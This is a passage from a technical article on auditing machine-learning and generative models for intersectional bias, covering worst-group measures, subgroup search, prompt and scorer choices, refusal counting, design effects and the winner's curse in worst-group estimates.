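The proof links the search to a prediction problem. Suppose someone sees only the applicants' protected attributes and has to guess the model's decisions. In the example where the model selects only Black men and white women, and the four groups are equally large, guessing "selected" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else would be right 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. Any rule that beats the coin toss identifies a group that the model treats differently, and any such group gives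 a rule that beats the coin toss. Finding a good rule when none fits the data perfectly is known as agnostic learning, and computer scientists believe it is hard even for simple kinds of rule. Hsu and colleagues showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that auditing general linear groups stays hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution, and even if the auditor only needs to determine whether an unfair group exists.

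These results concern the worst case, and a search on real data can still succeed. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* offers one method. For a hiring tool, it compares each subgroup's share of the recommended applicants with its share of the rejected applicants. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is the largest difference over all subgroups S:

MSD = max abs( P(S | recommended) − P(S | rejected) ).

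In the hiring table, Black women are 10 of the 800 recommended applicants (1.25 percent) and 90 of the 1,200 rejected ones (7.5 percent), so their discrepancy is 6.25 percentage points.

The number of people needed to estimate the MSD grows with the number of attributes, not with the far larger number of subgroups. If d is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller of the two samples, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

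true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 √( (2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) ).

With 10 attributes, 10,000 people in each sample and δ = 0.025, which gives a probability of 95 percent, the margin is 14 percentage points. With 20 attributes, the number of subgroups rises from about 59,000 to 3.5 billion, but the margin rises only to 19 points. Keeping it at 14 would take about 1.8 times as many people. A race attribute with nine categories has to enter the formula as nine yes-or-no attributes. The guarantee is also loose, since a margin of 14 points is much larger than the discrepancy in the hiring table.

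The method finds the subgroup using mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each attribute value has a variable that is 1 if the value is part of the subgroup's description and 0 if it is not. For example, setting only the variables for "female" and "Black" to 1 describes Black women. The solver looks for the settings with the largest discrepancy, and it can discard many settings at once when it has shown that none of them could beat the best one so far.

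The researchers tested this on US census data, with the residents of two states in place of recommended and rejected applicants. The data for Hawaii and Maine covered 13,837 people and 14 attributes, including race, age, disability and military service. These attributes define more than 5.7 billion subgroups, over 400,000 per person. Across ten datasets, the solver almost always found the subgroup with the largest discrepancy, and proved that it was the largest, within ten minutes. The exceptions were 13 runs on three datasets.

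In the census comparison, standard measures of the overall distance between two populations gave values of 0.15 to 0.2 both for Hawaii and Maine and for Mississippi and New Hampshire. The MSD, a worst-group measure, was about 0.7 for one pair and 0.3 for the other.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, a 2026 paper from the same group, compares the solver with GerryFair, the program based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. GerryFair searches for linear groups with a fast regression method that is not guaranteed to find the worst one. On samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets, the solver consistently found linear groups with notably more unfairness, so GerryFair may pass a model because it missed a worse group. Conjunctions were easier to search, and the solver found the worst one within ten minutes. They are also much easier to read. In data on travel time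 to work, the worst conjunction was "female and white", while the linear rule was an inequality with 18 coefficients.

Hsu and colleagues warn that a solver's failure to find an unfair group does not prove that a model is fair. Solvers are fast partly because they use rounding and shortcuts that can wrongly rule out a solution. An auditor can confirm a group the solver finds by counting its members and their outcomes, but has no such simple check when the solver finds nothing. The method is available in *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a free Python toolkit that can also test a subgroup the auditor names.

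### Weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues do not compare subgroups by their gaps alone. They multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population:

score = share of population × abs( overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate ).

A subgroup's score is its share of the population multiplied by its gap, and a model passes at level γ if no subgroup scores above γ. A 4-point gap for half the population scores 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, and a 50-point gap for 1 percent of the population scores 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, so the measure treats the 4-point gap as four times as serious. For false positive rates, the share counts only members of the subgroup who should have been rejected.

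Each subgroup's gap is weighted by its share of the people because small subgroups have more sampling error. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 people and the selection rate is near 50 percent. The standard error of the selection rate is 0.7 percentage points for a subgroup with half the people and 5 points for a subgroup with 1 percent of them. Multiplying by the share turns these into 0.35 and 0.05 points, so the small subgroup's weighted score is less noisy than the large one's. This lets an auditor estimate the weighted scores of a huge number of subgroups within one common margin of error, which is impossible for the gaps themselves.

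The weight also changes what "worst" means. A subgroup's score is the difference between the number of its members the model selected and the number it would have selected at the overall rate, divided by the whole population. In the hiring table, this difference is 30 people for every subgroup, so Black women and white men both score 30/2,000 = 0.015. By this measure, a 30-point gap for Black women is as bad as a 3-point gap for white men. Size weighting therefore reintroduces total harm into a measure meant to find the worst group.

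Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that weighting by subgroup size fails to protect small subgroups even when they face severe unfairness. A subgroup's score can never exceed its share of the population, so at γ = 0.01 a subgroup with under 1 percent of the people passes even if the model rejects all of them. Gohar and Cheng add that limiting the subgroups to make computation efficient risks the same gerrymandering the method was meant to prevent. They acknowledge that measures without the weight, such as the min-max ratio, run short of data when subgroups are small.

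Hsu and colleagues call the weight a "concession" to the difficulty of estimating gaps in small groups. That difficulty is real, but the weight is poorly matched to it, because sampling error depends on how many members of a subgroup are in the data, while the weight depends on the subgroup's share of the population. In an audit of ten million people, a subgroup that makes up 1 percent has 100,000 members, so the auditor can measure its selection rate very precisely. The weight would still reduce its gap to a hundredth of the measured value. Size weighting is easier to defend as a way to search very many subgroups than as a definition of which subgroup is treated worst.

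The MSD has no explicit weight, but the same objection applies to it. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that for any subgroup

discrepancy = size-weighted score / ( share selected × share rejected ).

The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the worst subgroup is always the same under both measures. In the hiring table, 0.015 / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.0625, the same 6.25 points as before. A small subgroup can only be a small share of the recommended applicants and a small share of the rejected ones, so the difference between these shares is also small. Neither measure includes the direction of the gap, so the worst subgroup may be one that the model favours.

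The same subgroup is worst on both measures, but its two values can be far apart. No discrepancy can exceed 1, so no size-weighted score can exceed the share selected times the share rejected. If an employer selects 1 percent of applicants, this maximum is 0.0099. Any model would meet a limit of γ = 0.02, however it chose those applicants. An auditor who uses a size-weighted limit has to consider the overall selection rate when setting it.

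### Choosing how much size should count

An auditor can adjust how much a group's size counts. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, multiply each group's gap by its share of the population raised to a power k. Setting k = 1 gives the size weighting of Kearns and colleagues, k = 0 counts every group equally, and values in between give partial weighting. Khani and colleagues apply the formula to a model's loss, but it works the same way for the selection rates in the hiring table.

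| Subgroup | Share | Gap | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = ½ | Score, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5% | 30 points | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| Black men | 15% | 10 points | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| White women | 30% | 5 points | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| White men | 50% | 3 points | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.03 |

The tie at k = 1 disappears as soon as k falls, and Black women become the subgroup with the largest score.

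A lower k requires more data. Khani and colleagues consider all possible groups and prove that a sample proportional to 1/ε^(2 + 2/k) is enough to estimate the largest score to within ε. By this formula, halving ε requires 16 times as many people when k = 1, 64 times as many when k = ½ and 1,024 times as many when k = ¼. At k = 0, no sample is large enough, because it could always miss a tiny group with terrible results. In tests on four datasets about crime, reoffending, credit and income, the largest score differed more between training and test data when k was smaller, and the group that produced it was smaller too.

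The impossibility result at k = 0 applies when the worst group can be any conceivable group, so it does not rule out reporting an unweighted worst-group value for a fixed list. For example, an auditor with four subgroups and enough people in each can estimate the last column of the table.

At the middle setting, k = ½, no subgroup's score can exceed the square root of the variance, provided the auditor weights each subgroup by its size when calculating the variance. In the hiring table, this square root is 0.085. Dividing it by the square root of a subgroup's share gives an upper limit on that subgroup's gap, which is 38 points for Black women (the actual gap is 30) and 12 points for white men. One summary figure can therefore limit the gap for every subgroup on the list, although the limit is weak for small ones.

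### Fixing the list before the results

The list of groups affects the result so much that an auditor should write it down before looking at any results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses a model that predicts public health care coverage to show that evaluation choices alone can produce vastly different fairness scores for the same model. Somebody could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. Choosing the groups after seeing the results allows the same manipulation, and it also lets a critic try combinations until one makes the model look bad.

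An auditor who fixes the list of groups in advance can still use an automated search by specifying which attributes and categories it may use, how many of them it may combine and how it will weight group size. Age and income also need cut-offs, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes that these can affect which subgroup comes out as the worst. Legal thresholds help where they exist. For example, US law on age discrimination in employment protects people aged 40 and over.

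The plan should also include a minimum group size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, examined three combinations of attributes chosen in advance, and these had the largest gaps in the audit. The gap for race combined with insurance averaged 0.70, more than for any single attribute. But the combinations split the patients into 8 to 14 subgroups, the smallest with 30 to 45 people, and the researchers had not set a minimum size for testing. They reported the gaps without testing them and did not claim them as findings.

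*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found it surprisingly common for fairness researchers to drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, even for protected attributes. They often do this for convenience, to reduce many groups to two, and sometimes for privacy. Some official rules also permit leaving out small groups. For example, New York City lets auditors of hiring tools exclude categories with less than 2 percent of the data.

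Merging groups can hide the high error rate that a worst-group value is meant to reveal. Suppose two groups of 50 people have error rates of 10 and 40 percent. Their combined rate is 25 percent, so if no other group has a higher rate, merging them lowers the worst-group value from 40 to 25 percent. Dropping both groups could lower it further, but neither step improves the model for anyone.

Merging groups is still reasonable in some cases. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) accepts an "other" category when a group has too few speakers to support any conclusion, but warns that it marginalises the identities of the people in it. According to the paper, there is also nothing to gain from dividing middle-aged speakers into narrow age bands, because age differences within that range are unlikely to affect speech recognition. One practitioner in the interview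 study worried that, when categories are very fine, a person who fits none of them becomes a group of one, though the system might have served that person better as part of a larger group.

An auditor who merges groups can publish the original counts and list the groups that were combined. When a group is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting its raw result, its size and a confidence interval, and treating the question of unfairness as unresolved. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor can examine other evidence, such as the model's inputs and how the organisation makes its decisions. For instance, a hiring tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment may disadvantage refugees, and an auditor can investigate this even if only a dozen refugees applied.

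## Collecting group results from generative models

In a classifier audit, the auditor usually starts from a fixed set of cases and checks one decision for each. To audit a generative model, the auditor has to write the prompts, decide how many outputs to collect from each, choose a scorer (a word list, a second language model or human raters) to label the outputs, and set a rule for handling refusals. Each of these choices can change the worst-group value, and sometimes which group has it.

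### One model, four kinds of prompt

The word-list audit of Christian and Muslim men and women by Vladimirova and colleagues, described earlier, also tested how much the prompts matter. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each prompt named the person's sex, religion and occupation (CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher) and belonged to one of four prompt families, which asked for different kinds of text:

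- a professional description of a job applicant
- a story about the person at work
- a bullet-point account of a workplace incident
- a human resources (HR) memo assessing the person as a candidate

With five paraphrases of each request, this made 320 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is), using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each temperature, for 3,200 outputs in all. The table shows the share of outputs that contained a word from their stereotype list.

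| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Group average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| All four pooled | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

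An auditor who flags any group whose rate exceeds 5 percent would flag all four groups with story prompts but none with HR memos, even though the model is the same. The worst-off group is Christian men in the job applicant descriptions and Muslim men in the other three prompt families. It also varies by occupation. Muslim men have the highest pooled rate among CEOs, engineers and teachers, but Christian men have the highest among nurses, at 15 percent.

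Vladimirova and colleagues describe the four groups as near-identical once the families are pooled. In their figure caption, they put every gap between groups at or below 5 percent, then give the largest as six percentage points. The appendix supports the larger figure, with a title such as "Mr" appearing in 23.4 percent of texts about Christian men and 17.4 percent of those about Muslim women. The gap in stereotype rates is also above 5 points, at 5.1, while the gaps on the other six metrics are below 5. "Near-identical" is generous, since the pooled stereotype rate for Muslim men is about twice the rate for Muslim women. All four pooled stereotype rates are above 5 percent, so the model would clearly fail a 5 percent limit on each group's rate but only narrowly fail a 5-point limit on the gap.

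Some figures in the appendix's text don't match its tables. For example, the text gives Muslim women's rate in the HR memos as 6.5 percent, but the table gives 1 percent. The table is more credible because its four family rates average to the pooled rate.

### Worst group and worst prompt family

The highest rate in the table, 23 percent, is a maximum over both groups and prompt families. Taking these maxima separately gives different figures:

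| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Pool the families, then take the worst group | 10.4% (Muslim men) |
| Average the groups, then take the worst family | 19.0% (stories) |
| Take the worst combination of group and family | 23.0% (stories about Muslim men) |

Most of the 23 percent comes from the story prompts, which have a high rate for every group. The rate for Muslim men is only 4 points above the average for stories. Reporting 23 percent as the worst-group value would make the difference between groups look much larger than it is.

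The high rate for stories may partly be an artefact of the scorer. The stories were about 130 words long and most other texts were 100 to 115, so the stories had more chances to include a listed word. Some listed words, such as "emotional", are also common in ordinary fiction.

An auditor who knows how people will use the model can weight the families by expected use. For a product that writes 90 percent job applicant descriptions and 10 percent stories, the worst-off group is Christian men, at 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 21 = 8.0 percent. If HR memos replace the descriptions, the worst-off group is Muslim men, at 5.9 percent. A weighted average over families can hide a rare but harmful use, just as an average over people can hide a small group, so the auditor should also publish the rates for each family.

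### Wording, settings and random seeds

Small changes in wording also affect results, though less than a change of family does. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on a set of statements, using five wordings of the same question. In 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model's choice changed at least once. Some of this was randomness. On a smaller matched set, 10.5 percent of choices changed across three wordings, compared with 6.3 percent across three identical requests.

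Each model's bias score changed by 5 to 14 points between prompt wordings. The models' ranking changed much less, and the same model came first every time. Comparing models on identical prompts is therefore safer than judging one model against a fixed limit. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found broadly consistent fairness results when it reworded questions about images, with a few large exceptions.

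The pooled worst-group value in the Qwen audit was nearly the same at the low temperature (10.5 percent) and the high one (10.3 percent) because two large changes cancelled out. For Muslim men, the higher temperature raised the rate in stories from 17 to 29 percent and lowered it in incident reports from 18 to 8 percent.

To isolate the effect of the random seed, Vladimirova and colleagues took one paraphrase from each family and ran the same prompts with five seeds. The worst-group rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 percent. Each seed produced 32 texts per group (four families, four occupations and two temperatures), so these rates correspond to 3 and 4 flagged texts, and the range probably reflects a difference of one text. That difference could change the verdict only if the limit lay between the two rates.

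The same researchers asked a model from the French company Mistral which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a manager and which an assistant. With a hint meant to favour Elena, the model chose her in 50 percent of answers and Philippe in 26 percent at the low temperature. At the higher temperature, it chose Elena in 26 percent and Philippe in 28 percent. Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so Philippe led by only one answer. It is more accurate to say that Elena's lead disappeared than that the verdict flipped, as the researchers describe it.

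A prompt can also reveal that it is a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt made testing or gender more noticeable. An audit that states each person's sex and religion outright, as the Qwen audit does, could therefore get more careful answers than ordinary users would.

The format of a model's answers affects what an audit can detect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) varied the qualifications on résumés in 56 combinations of job and evaluating model. The models' numerical scores reflected differences in required qualifications in 39 combinations, but their yes-or-no decisions did so in only 15. For preferred qualifications, the counts were 27 and 1. An audit that collects only yes-or-no answers may therefore also miss differences between groups.

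### Errors made by the scorer

A scorer that makes mistakes equally often for every group distorts the measured level of harm but may leave the ranking of groups intact. A scorer that makes more mistakes about one group is a greater danger. Suppose 5 percent of the texts about groups A and B are really stereotyped, and the scorer catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless texts about A and 6 percent of those about B. The measured rates are 6.9 and 10.7 percent, so the scorer alone has created a gap of nearly 4 points. Collecting more outputs would make this false gap look more certain without reducing it.

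When a language model does the scoring, the wording of its prompt can also affect the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two answers to each of ten questions, under two wordings of the instructions with the same meaning. The majority verdict over 20 trials differed between the wordings in 5 of 20 cases.

Asking the same judge model to rate an item repeatedly helps little, because a model that scores a text wrongly once tends to repeat the error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using a different scorer is a better check, especially if human raters review a sample from every group.

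### Refusals

The Qwen audit had almost no refusals, at most one in 800 for any group. When refusals are common, the way the auditor counts them can decide the result. In the study of everyday situations described earlier, Llama 3.1 answered 17 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 40 of 60 about Americans, and refused the rest. If, hypothetically, five answers about each group were stereotyped, the rates would be 29% for North Koreans and 12.5% for Americans as a share of answers, but 8.3% for both groups as a share of prompts.

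| Treatment of refusals | North Koreans | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 of 17 (29%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Keep them as harmless | 5 of 60 (8%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Count them as failures | 48 of 60 (80%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Each row measures something different. Dropping refusals measures the quality of the answers people receive, and counting them as harmless measures how often a prompt leads to a stereotype. The last row measures how often someone fails to get a good answer. An auditor can avoid choosing among these measures by publishing the refusal rate and the stereotype rate separately for every group.

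Whether a refusal is harmful depends on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used 800 templates that asked for toxic text about a group, such as an essay arguing that its members should not hold important jobs. They filled in the templates with 41 groups and sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Refusing these requests protects the group, so the worst-off groups are those with the lowest refusal rates, and counting refusals as harms would reverse the ranking. The worst-off groups included Americans, Canadians and French people among nationalities, and Taoists among religions. The models refused most often for Mexicans, transgender people, Jews and Muslims.

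Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combined groups. When a rarely refused gender was combined with an often refused nationality or religion, the group's refusal rate usually fell between the rates for the two attributes. In GPT-4o, however, some groups that combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion were refused more often than transgender people with no nationality or religion specified.

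The researchers counted partial refusals separately, because a model may add a disclaimer and then write the toxic text anyway. They sorted about 72 percent of responses with a list of refusal phrases and had a language model classify the rest. This method scored 92 percent against two human annotators' labels on 500 responses, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

### Why repeated outputs count for less

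The Qwen audit has 800 outputs per group, but they come from only 80 prompts. If the model writes "emotional" once in response to a prompt about a nurse's first week, it will probably do so again for the same prompt. Ten outputs from that prompt therefore contain less information than one output from each of ten different prompts.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey researcher Leslie Kish. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For m outputs per prompt, it is approximately

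design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, or the share of all variation that comes from differences between prompts. If r is 0, the outputs are independent. If r is 1, every repeat gives the same result and adds nothing.

Vladimirova and colleagues do not report r, but 0.3 is a plausible value. With ten outputs per prompt, it gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 800 outputs are equivalent to 800/3.7, or about 216, independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured an r of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers were therefore equivalent to 407 independent ones.

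Correcting for the design effect multiplies the width of a confidence interval by its square root, which is 1.9 here. For Muslim men's pooled rate of 10.4 percent, the simple 95 percent interval is 8.3 to 12.5 percent, and the corrected interval is 6.3 to 14.4 percent.

Each family has only 200 outputs per group, equivalent to about 54 independent outputs under the same assumption. The interval for Muslim men is then about 12 to 34 percent in stories and extends up to about 9 percent in HR memos. The difference between the two families is still about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But the HR memo results do not show that every group's true rate is below 5 percent, even though every measured rate is.

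The formula applies to the rate of a single group. A comparison of two groups needs a different method because the auditor used the same 80 requests for both and changed only the person's identity. A request that produces many flagged words for everyone raises both rates, and this effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect to a matched comparison like this can correct in the wrong direction. It is better to calculate the difference between the groups for each request and treat the 80 differences as the sample.

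Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took this approach in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of hiring decisions. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings and treated the average difference within each posting as one observation. The correction did not change any of their main conclusions.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that different test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, which makes the responses within each family correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on mathematics questions generated from templates. As the number of templates decreased, the share of simple confidence intervals that contained the reference score fell from 99 to 54 percent. For ten templates with ten questions each, the design effect correction raised the simple standard error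 from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore write more prompts instead of collecting more outputs from each. If r is 0.3, 400 prompts with two outputs each would be worth about 615 independent outputs. Eighty prompts would be worth no more than 267 (80/0.3), however many outputs the auditor collected from each.

### When combined groups reverse the average

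In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned qualifications and names that signalled race and gender. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and white women 0.22 higher, but Black men scored 0.30 lower. Together, the three groups scored 0.10 points higher than white men, an average that suggests a small advantage for minority candidates and hides the lower scores of Black men.

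About 35 percent of candidates reached the pass mark of 80. Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. If the groups were of equal size, the pass rates would be roughly 33 percent for Black men and 36 percent for Black women, which gives an impact ratio above 0.9. The result reversed direction for Black men, but the gap was fairly small.

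VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the comparison to five models. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé ranking in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* and also found discrimination especially against Black men. The University of Washington reports that the three models Wilson and Caliskan tested never favoured Black men's names over white men's. But those models favoured women's names only 11 percent of the time, so the two research groups' results agree about Black men but not about women.

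Gao and colleagues asked 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 whether fictional candidates should get a phone interview. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white names, by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. The researchers created candidates in all four combinations of race and gender but reported the racial and gender gaps separately. These averages could hide a penalty for Black men if the models favoured Black women strongly enough.

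Their result for GPT-3.5 also conflicts with the earlier one. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points when it gave yes-or-no answers, but favoured women by 0.45 points on the 100-point scale when An and colleagues asked for scores. The experiments also used different candidate profiles and possibly different versions of the model, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, tested combinations of attributes by adding a second attribute to existing test questions that mentioned one. For example, "woman" might become "Black woman", while everything else stayed the same. Ten models wrote continuations, and a language model scored the bias in them from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-235B, adding "White" to questions about gender raised the score by 4.8 points and adding "Black" lowered it by 3.8, so the average change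 was an increase of only half a point. Adding "White" raised the score for all ten models, while adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four.

Adding any word might change a model's answers, so the researchers also inserted "standing" in a task where five models had to choose an answer. This changed the models' average accuracy score by less than 0.01, compared with 0.02 for "White" and 0.10 for "Black".

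To check their scorer, they also had a second language model rescore the continuations. It agreed with the first scorer on the direction of the change in 32 of 40 cases, and human raters agreed with the first scorer in 35 of 40. For Qwen3-235B, all three agreed on both directions but not on the size. The increase from adding "White" was 4.8 points for the first scorer, 8.7 for the second and 2.0 for the humans.

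The direction of bias can also depend on which attributes the auditor combines. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). When the text contained the answer, the models were more accurate on questions combining race and social class if the right answer matched a stereotype, but on questions combining race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer contradicted one. When the text did not contain the answer, the models usually chose "unknown", which was correct but left few other answers for comparing groups.

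In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain science and mathematics problems to students with different backgrounds, and measured the school grade level of the writing. They reported both an average and a worst case. The average metric measures how far student profiles typically are from the mean, and the maximum metric measures the gap between the highest and lowest profiles. A low average with a high maximum suggests that a few profiles account for most of the harm.

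Taken alone, race and caste had no significant effect in most conditions. But the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, which also differed in attributes such as income and disability, reached 2.55 grade levels. One model's explanations for disabled students were 1.06 grade levels simpler among Scheduled Tribes, a disadvantaged category in Indian law, and 0.54 simpler among Scheduled Castes.

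This supports checking combinations, although the 2.55 figure is uncertain. The researchers sampled only 100 of 5,184 possible Indian profiles and 100 of 4,860 American ones, so they may have missed worse cases. On the other hand, the difference between the highest and lowest of many noisy results tends to be too large. A simpler explanation is also not always worse, though here the models had no evidence of what each student could understand.

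### Image models

In many image audits, the prompt does not mention a group. The auditor asks for "a portrait of a CEO" and counts who appears in the pictures. Each group's result is its share of the images, which the auditor needs to compare with a target. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives the example of a model that depicted women in about 10 percent of its pictures of engineers, though women made up 25 percent of the engineers in its training data. The model's share is about 15 percentage points below the share in the training data and about 40 points below an equal split.

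Bias in image models can look much stronger when groups are defined by both race and gender. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* examined CLIP, the component of the image generator Stable Diffusion that connects words with pictures. CLIP associated men with science and women with the arts, with an effect size of 0.63 standard deviations. The effect size rose to 1.48 when the comparison was between white men and Black women. Because the second comparison changes race and gender together, it cannot separate their effects. Bias in CLIP also does not show how often the finished pictures are biased.

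Smith and colleagues found that automated audits that combine attributes usually cover only gender and race. Most researchers measured how far results were from an ideal without deciding what distance was acceptable, and studies of image quality across groups rarely accounted for sampling error. By contrast, *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a confidence interval and a tolerance of 0.10 to reach a separate verdict at each guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. To save computing time, it draws its 1,000 samples per setting from a simplified model of the generator, so the verdict also depends on how well that model approximates the generator.

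Image systems refuse requests too. In one case from the survey, a user asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and the system replied that the request might break its content policy. An audit that counts only generated images would miss such refusals.

### System cards and Fairness Cards

Developers often publish a technical report or system card that describes a new model's tests and known risks. Vladimirova and colleagues reviewed several and found little that outsiders could use to compare how models treat different groups. OpenAI's GPT-5 report mentions a test on the bias benchmark BBQ, and Mistral's Mixtral report gives results from BBQ and one other bias benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro card concentrates on safety and review processes, and the DeepSeek 3 report has little or no explicit discussion of bias. Their review mentions no worst-group figure from any of these documents,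 which date from 2024 and 2025.

A system card can also leave unclear what the developer counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines a card that reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, although the developer had scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.2 to 1.2 percent. This is the rate that matters to users, because they receive responses, but the card does not give enough information to calculate it.

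Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard disclosure called a Fairness Card for any generative model that someone benchmarks, compares or deploys. It would list the groups tested, including at least those defined by pairs of the main attributes, and describe the prompts, paraphrases, temperatures, seeds, scorer and treatment of refusals. They also want developers to publish worst-group values and show how much the results vary across paraphrases and seeds. For a commercial product, the card would cover the whole system that users meet, including its safety filters, because these can cause refusals that the underlying model would not.

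Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look good and describe them accurately. The card would at least let an outside auditor repeat the test and then try other prompts. Selective reporting would be harder if the developer chose the prompt families before seeing any results and kept them for later versions of the model.

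## Why the worst of many noisy results looks worse than it is

The published worst-group values that the Fairness Card would require tend to be too high, even when every group result behind them is unbiased. This is the upward bias mentioned earlier, which statisticians call the winner's curse. It can make a model that treats every group identically look seriously unfair.

### The expected maximum

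Suppose two groups both have a true error rate of 10 percent, and a sample measures each as either 8 or 12 percent with equal chances. Each measurement is right on average. But the higher of the two is 12 percent in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 8 percent in the other, so it averages 11 percent.

The general argument is nearly as short. Let μₖ be the true error rate of subgroup k and Yₖ the measured rate, and write E[ ] for the average over many repeated samples. Let j be the true worst group, the one that would fare worst with unlimited data. In any sample, the highest measured rate is at least as high as the rate measured for j, so

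E[max Yₖ] ≥ E[Yⱼ] = μⱼ = max μₖ.

If each group's measured rate is unbiased, the expected value of the highest measured rate is at least the highest true rate. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. The two are equal only if the true worst group has the highest measured rate in every sample. If another group can exceed it by chance, the measured worst-group rate is too high on average.

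The size of the excess is easiest to calculate when all groups have the same true rate p and the same standard error σ. The measured rates then behave roughly like draws from a normal distribution, and

expected worst-group value ≈ p + c × σ,

where c is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for it, which for the maximum reduces to

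c = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, Φ(x)^(K−1) is the chance that all the other draws are lower, and any of the K draws could be the highest. In a table from the University of Washington, c is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. It is 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.51 for 100.

In the table below, every group has a true error rate of 10 percent.

| Groups | People per group | Standard error | c | Expected worst-group value |
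|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 4.2 points | 1.87 | 17.9% |
| 20 | 500 | 1.3 points | 1.87 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 points | 2.51 | 20.6% |

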